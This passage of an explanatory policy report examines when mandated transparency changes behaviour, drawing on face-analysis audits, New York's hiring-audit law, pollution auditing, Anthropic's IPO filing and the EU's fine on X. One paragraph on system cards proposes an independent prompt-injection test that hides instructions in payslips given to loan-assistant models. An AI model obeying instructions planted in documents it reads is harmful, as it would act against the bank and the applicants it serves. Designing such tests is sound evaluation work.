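| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points | 8.7% |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the named companies. Amazon still misclassified 31.4% of these women and Kairos 22.5%.

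Without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can say whether they had improved more slowly than the named companies. Face analysis was also improving generally. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the study probably prompted at least part of the work. Naming several companies together probably helped, because a company that did nothing could expect to look worse than its rivals in the next comparison.

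The follow-up also showed the value of an independent check. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, which would have led a customer who relied on it to think the problem was almost solved. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident.

The improvement was limited to what the researchers had measured. A company can fix the error that a public test exposes and leave related errors in place. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on the different task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

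### The hiring audits that few employers published

New York City tried to make this kind of measurement compulsory with Local Law 144, enacted in 2021. The law prohibits employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

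The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

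Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each as a determined job seeker might. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit report.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human. Suppose two employers rank candidates with the same software, but one gives the ranking 60% of the weight and interviews 40%, while the other does the reverse. Only the first has to commission an audit, and candidates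 cannot see the weights.

When a report is missing, the employer might therefore not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is not covered, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

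Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The fine for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports did. The economists' argument that silence reveals bad results fails here because an employer's silence has so many innocent explanations.

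Even the published figures may be too favourable. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every report they could find up to November 2024. They found 44, covering 116 audits and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked data on some applicants' sex or ethnicity. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.84. But if another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women, of whom the tool advanced eight, the true ratio would be 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Some employers or auditors also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether a tool had improved.

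New York City did little to find violations of its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

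The law did change some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Candidates for those jobs avoid a possibly biased tool, but nobody has to measure the bias of the human recruiters who assess them instead. The published reports cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination overall, and this remains unknown.

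### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure usually fails, and have called it a "spectacular failure". In their view, most people do not want to study complicated information before every decision, and do not have time to read all the disclosures they receive. Simplifying a disclosure helps little, because the choice itself is still complicated. Lawmakers keep adding requirements anyway, because disclosure costs the government little and few people object to it.

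Fung, Graham and Weil are more optimistic. They argue that disclosure works when it fits into both sides' routines, so that people get useful facts when they are making a decision and the organisation notices when their choices change. Los Angeles restaurant grades were their model case. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, as Ho and colleagues point out, once called the grades an "emblem of simplification", though they later doubted the size of the health effect.

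The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mostly right about documents that require ordinary people to understand something complicated, such as a loan contract. But disclosure can also work through investors, journalists or rivals, even if most of the public never reads it. For example, few people affected by face analysis are likely to have read *Gender Shades*.

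| Case | Comparable measure | Who could act | What a bad result cost | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Letter grade | Diners | Revenue | County inspectors | Higher scores, health effect unproven |
| Toxics inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Investors, press, neighbours | Market value, reputation | Weak | Large reported cuts, some doubtful |
| Calorie labels | Calories | Diners | Little | Limited | Small change in purchases, perhaps lighter new dishes |
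| Advisers in the coin experiment | None | Advisees, who could only guess | Nothing | None | Worse advice |
| *Gender Shades* | Error rate by group | Press, customers, rivals | Reputation, possibly sales | Independent tests | Large, fast improvement |
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratio | Candidates, who rarely found it | Risk of lawsuits | Weak | Few reports |

A comparable measure is useful but not enough, since calorie labels and Local Law 144 both had one. The audience can be small if the organisation cares what those people think. How much the organisation stands to lose from a bad result seems to matter more. In the coin experiment, advisers lost nothing by exaggerating, and they exaggerated more with disclosure than without it.

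But the threat of losses that pushes an organisation to improve also gives it a reason to hide. New York employers could keep their results secret, and many may have done so, whereas the companies in *Gender Shades* could not because the researchers had tested the products themselves. A disclosure rule that threatens companies with real losses therefore needs someone other than those companies to decide who is covered and to check what they publish.

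Outside audits can be unreliable when companies choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In that group, false reports that a plant met the standard fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. This is the strongest evidence of cause and effect among these cases, and it suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid can change how an organisation behaves.

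### An AI label, a system card and a training data summary

An AI label meets few of these conditions. People can learn from it that AI is present, but they can't use it to compare chatbots, because a company with a harmful chatbot shows the same label as a company with a good one. Labels therefore give companies little reason to improve their systems, though they may give some a reason to avoid AI or the label. A missing label on an article is as ambiguous as a missing audit report in New York, because of the EU's human-review exemption.

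A system card has a better audience because a bank or software company can choose another model, and losing such customers would hurt the developer. But the results are hard to compare and verify, because developers choose many of their own tests and mostly run them themselves. IBM's 3.5% shows how much a company's choice of method can make its reported results look better. The closest equivalent to *Gender Shades* would be an independent test of every leading model on the same task, with the companies named. For the loan assistant, testers could hide instructions in 1,000 payslips and publish how often each model followed them. They would have to change the test regularly, or developers might protect their models only against the tricks it contained.

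Like a hiring audit, a training data summary can create legal risk for the company that writes it. A specific summary could help copyright owners sue, so companies are likely to write vague ones.

Outsiders can check more easily who has failed to publish under the EU rule than under New York's. The EU rule applies to providers of general-purpose models however much weight their customers give to the output, and the leading models are public products. Outsiders can list the models that should have a summary and look for those without one, as the AI Accountability Lab has done. Nobody could make such a list of New York employers. But a list of missing summaries only pushes companies to publish something. To make the summaries more specific, the AI Office would have to reject vague ones or let an auditor that the company did not choose compare them with the data.

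## Can transparency limit the power of AI companies?

Disclosure can limit an AI company's power when the people who learn something can act on it, for example by suing the company, fining it or taking their business elsewhere. Otherwise it changes little. In autumn 2026 Anthropic told investors that they would have almost no say in running the company, and they still bought a record amount of its shares. The EU had more success with the social network X, which promised researchers better access to its data after being fined, but the promise came two and a half years after the investigation began.

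### What the power consists of

An AI company's power is its ability to make decisions that others have to live with. Much of this power comes from computing and capital. Anthropic's computing commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That month the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*). A university or start-up cannot match such sums, however much it knows about how Anthropic builds its models.

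Distribution and data matter too. Google can put its AI summaries above search results that people already use, and any company with a popular chatbot collects conversations that rivals cannot copy. Customers then become dependent as they build products and train staff around one supplier's model. An outage like Fable 5's in June 2026 can leave them stranded. (That outage followed an order from the US government, so governments can still overrule these companies.)

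AI companies also influence the law. They employ many of the people who understand the newest models, so lawmakers rely on them for advice. Their executives have unusual access to political leaders, and met President Trump in September 2026 while California's governor was deciding whether to sign several AI bills.

### Why seeing is not enough

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute the usual argument for transparency, that people who can observe a system will understand it and can then govern it. They set out ten limits of transparency. The most important one for corporate power is that publicity works through shame or fear, so it has little effect on a company that can withstand both. Their example is data brokers, which have kept trading personal information despite years of calls for openness. If people learn about an abuse and it continues, they may become more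 cynical.

A company can also disclose so much that nobody finds the important part. Ananny and Crawford mention an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing hundreds of reams of paper. Important information can be hard to find even when nobody means to hide it. In Anthropic's long system card for Fable 5, for example, a warning that matters to banks is in the pages on chemical weapons.

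Disclosure can also shift responsibility to the recipient. Once a bank has told an applicant that AI helps to assess loans, it may treat her decision to apply as acceptance of the system. She is then expected to find out how the system works, judge whether it is fair and compare it with those of other banks, which may tell her nothing. Ananny and Crawford think few real markets allow people to do this.

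Finally, looking inside a model may not reveal why it made a mistake. Even engineers with full access often cannot tell, and the model may have changed by the time they investigate. Ananny and Crawford prefer to examine the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions rather than the model alone. For the loan assistant, that would include the bank's lending targets and the time the loan officer has for each case. The article *Transparent to whom?* concludes that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to question what they see.

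These arguments show that disclosure is not enough by itself, but they don't show that it is useless. Ananny and Crawford accept that outsiders may need to see a system's code to hold anyone accountable for the system. They wrote before most of today's AI disclosure duties existed, so they could not consider what happens when companies face large fines for breaking transparency rules.

### Disclosure in place of stricter rules

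Critics also suspect that companies favour disclosure because it displaces rules that would restrict what they do. A transparency law lets politicians say they have acted, while a company that already publishes safety reports can carry on much as before. Such a company may gain from the law, because its rivals have to start publishing too.

Two American states seem to fit this pattern. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their own safety plans and follow them. Colorado's original AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, but its replacement relies mostly on notices, explanations and the chance to challenge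 a decision.

But it isn't clear that disclosure displaced stricter rules in California. Newsom had already vetoed the stricter bill, so the alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. The charge is more convincing when a transparency law would also prevent stricter ones. If Congress required developers to publish safety frameworks and overrode state laws in exchange, people in states with stronger rules could end up with less protection. It therefore matters which state laws a federal disclosure bill, such as the draft that Anthropic shared with Congress, would override.

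### Open models and concentrated computing

Some companies go further than publishing documents and let anyone download their models. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, West and Whittaker dispute the common claim that this spreads power. They accept that open models can let people inspect, reuse and adapt a system to some degree. But building a leading model, or running one for millions of users, still takes computing, data and skilled labour that only a few companies have. Those companies can also benefit from openness, since outside developers improve their software for free and learn to build with their tools. Some have used the language of openness to argue for lighter regulation.

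A downloaded model does not come with a data centre, as Widder and colleagues point out. A software company that runs an open model for a bank still has to rent computing, and British financial firms get most of theirs from three suppliers. But openness does make the software company less dependent on the model's developer, who cannot withdraw the downloaded model, raise its price or secretly change it. The company could also move the model to another cloud provider if the first one treated it badly. Open models therefore reduce the power of model developers more than the power of cloud providers, and Google and Amazon are in both businesses.

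### Why other checks need facts

Supporters of transparency can reply that every stronger check on a company depends on information. Courts cannot award damages and competition authorities cannot break up an arrangement if nobody knows what the company did.

The copyright case against Anthropic shows how a small disclosure can lead to a large one. In 2024 three authors sued the company over Books3, a collection of pirated books within a public dataset that Anthropic had acknowledged using. Evidence that the company had to hand over in the lawsuit showed that it had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Those downloads were the basis of the $1.5 billion settlement. Without Anthropic's acknowledgment, the authors would have had much less to put in their original complaint.

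Competition authorities usually need documents that no company would publish. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. It had used legal orders to obtain the details, and found that some developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. Such an investment helps a developer compete but also ties it to a supplier, which a regulator could miss if it saw only the announced sum.

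Workers can use information in negotiations. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won a contract that requires studios to tell writers if AI generated any of the material they receive from the studio. The notice helps the union enforce other parts of the contract, such as the rule against using an AI-written draft to reduce a writer's credit. The guild could insist on these terms because its members had been on strike for nearly five months.

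Press coverage and protest can push an AI company to change even when critics have no legal right to demand it. Within days of the complaints about Fable 5's hidden safeguard, Anthropic agreed to make it visible. The people who objected were paying customers and well-known researchers, and the change was easy for Anthropic to make. A model developer would probably not have responded as quickly to loan applicants complaining about a bank's assistant.

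These examples partly answer the objection that disclosure shifts too much responsibility onto individuals. That happens mainly when no organisation acts for them. Most writers do not have to study how studios use AI, because their union does it for them, and the authors in the Anthropic settlement did not each have to investigate the company's downloads.

### What users, customers, employees and courts can do

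A user who dislikes what she learns about a chatbot can leave, but a company with hundreds of millions of users will not notice. She has more influence if many others leave for the same reason, which requires someone to spread the information. An applicant whose bank uses an AI assistant cannot switch assistants, because the bank chose it. Her power comes from the right to demand an explanation or challenge a refusal, and disclosure helps her mainly by letting her know when to use that right.

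A **business customer** has more leverage, but only if it can afford to leave. Suppose a bank learns that its assistant makes mistakes costing €50,000 a year more than a rival product's would. Testing the rival and retraining staff would cost €300,000:

years to recover the cost of switching = €300,000 ÷ €50,000 = 6

Few banks would switch, since both products will probably have changed completely within six years. The supplier knows this and has little reason to improve. If common technical standards cut the cost of switching to €50,000, the bank would recover it in one year and could credibly threaten to leave, so the same disclosure would give the bank much more power.

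**Employees** know more than any outsider and are hard to replace. They can refuse work, resign or report a danger. But many also own shares in their employer, so a disclosure that hurts the company could cost them a lot of money. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only some safety staff.

**Courts** can force a company to produce evidence and pay for harm, but only after someone has sued, usually after the damage is done. A settlement can end a case before the public has seen most of the evidence. Courts are also better at dealing with an identifiable loss, such as a copied book, than with a general concern that a few companies have become too powerful.

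### What investors learned from Anthropic

Investors receive some of the most reliable information that AI companies publish. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the statement contains a materially false claim or omits a material fact, buyers can sue, and they need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is weaker, because only the attorney general can seek penalties and the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

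Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, described an unusual division of control. The table also draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
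| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

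An investor who bought every Class A share would still lose a vote against the founders' single share. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. The founders' control ends only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

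The trust is supposed to hold Anthropic to its stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely.

None of this put investors off. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher on 19 November, at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Investors may have had good financial reasons not to mind. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class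 trailed by 2.4 points.

Securities law ensured that buyers in the offering knew what they were getting and could refuse it or offer less. Perhaps they would have paid more for shares with real votes, but there is no comparison to test this. Disclosure could not give them a vote, and the offering raised $81.3 billion for Anthropic and its selling shareholders while leaving the founders in control.

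The financial disclosures also needed interpretation. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put Anthropic's losses in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, while Mowshowitz read the same filing and called the company profitable. He attributed a loss of about $80 billion to Anthropic's rising value, which increased the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares. Cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. According to Rijo, an amended filing in November then showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The size of Anthropic's commitments also depends on what one counts. Hoffman and colleagues reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, less than half of Rijo's figure for all computing commitments.

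Other people can use information intended for investors. A bank can judge whether its supplier is likely to survive, and a competition authority can see that Amazon and Google own shares in a company whose models compete with their own. The public could learn that, in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

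But securities law protects people from losing money on shares, so it covers other dangers only when they could affect the share price. Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing, as Lichtenberg notes, but Mowshowitz thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Listing a risk also protects the company, because shareholders cannot easily claim later that the risk was hidden. This gives companies a reason to list every danger without explaining most of them.

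### What regulators achieved with X

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, gives qualified researchers a right to study the largest platforms' public data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches. X's paid blue check marks misled users, its public database of advertisements was unreliable and incomplete, and it obstructed researchers. X's terms banned researchers from collecting public posts with software, and its official procedure for granting access added further obstacles.

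| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The European Commission opened its investigation |
| 5 December 2025 | It fined X |
| 16 February 2026 | X, its owner X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk each challenged the decision in court |
| 15 June 2026 | A board of national regulators judged X's plan for improvement insufficient |
| 16 July 2026 | The European Commission accepted the plan |
| 24 September 2026 | The US Justice Department applied to support X in court |
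| January 2027 | X must have carried out the plan, and an outside audit follows |

According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to process researchers' applications faster, give them free data and stop prohibiting them from collecting public posts. It also promised to publish more information about advertisements. The national regulators' main concern was the audit, and the Commission added several clarifications before accepting the plan. X must follow any recommendations the auditor makes. Until the audit, outsiders will not know how much access has improved.

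X is meanwhile trying to overturn the decision. heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* describes three separate cases. In one, X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission interpreted the researchers' right too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026). It also objects that the fine did not account for how new this type of violation was and covered a period before X.AI Holdings existed. If the court agrees about the researchers' right, X could have grounds to withdraw some of the access it has promised.

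The fine was small for such a wealthy group. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that it was lower than expected and not based on the revenues of Musk's wider businesses. It equals about 0.2% of the $75 billion that SpaceX, now X's parent company, raised in its IPO. The prospect of further penalties probably mattered more, since the Commission can impose periodic fines if violations continue.

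The US government's support for X shows how a company's political influence can weaken a transparency rule. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Justice Department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. American officials have also called the DSA censorship, but that criticism does not fit this decision well, because none of the three breaches concerned a failure to remove posts. The Commission replied that it would defend the fine in court and that the case would change nothing.

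Access to X's data could help researchers study AI as well as social media. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers many questions publicly on X, so researchers could measure how often those answers are false or abusive. They still couldn't see private conversations with Grok, and the AI Act gives them no similar right to data from chatbots. Such a right would be harder to create for chatbots, because most conversations with them are private and companies would have to remove personal details before sharing them.

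### From publishing plans to blocking training

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that the largest AI developers should have to publish a safety framework and a system card, and that lying about compliance should be illegal. It opposed rigid government standards, arguing that testing methods go out of date within months. It endorsed SB 53 that September.

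On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more than disclosure in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading companies. The government would be able to block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

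Suppose a developer finds signs that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon, but wants to keep training it. Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, the company would have to describe its assessment honestly and could then go ahead. Under the 2026 proposal, the government could refuse to let it go ahead, so the company would not have the final decision.

The registration statement suggests one reason for Anthropic to want a law. According to Mowshowitz, the company said it would accept evaluators on its own, but that other steps to slow down had to apply across the industry. A company that fears losing to its rivals has good reason to want them to slow down at the same time. Amodei has since gone a little further alone, delaying the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

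Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic could certainly gain, because if every company has to wait 90 days, the leaders stay ahead and a challenger loses time it might have used to catch up. Officials would also need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies or hope to.

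On the other hand, the plan would restrict Anthropic's own core business, since the waiting period applies to using AI to build better AI. It is aimed at frontier developers, so the software company behind a loan assistant would not have to wait. A company that is sincerely worried about safety, but would lose too much by stopping alone, would also be likely to propose that rivals slow down together. A self-interested company and a sincere one would make much the same proposal, so Anthropic's motives are a poor guide to whether the plan is good. The text of a bill would be more informative, particularly which companies it covers, which state laws it overrides and who appoints the officials.

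Anthropic campaigned for transparency laws and later asked for stricter ones, which also counts against the simplest version of the claim that companies support disclosure to avoid regulation. But asking for stricter laws has few consequences for a company while none exist, and Anthropic's support will be more convincing if it continues once a regulator proposes to block one of its own models.

A government with that power would depend on disclosure even more than California does now, because it could not identify risky training without detailed information about models still in development. The law should also require the government to publish its reasons for stopping a training run, with only dangerous details removed, and let the company appeal to a court. Otherwise, an official could secretly stop a company's training run to punish a critic or help a competitor.
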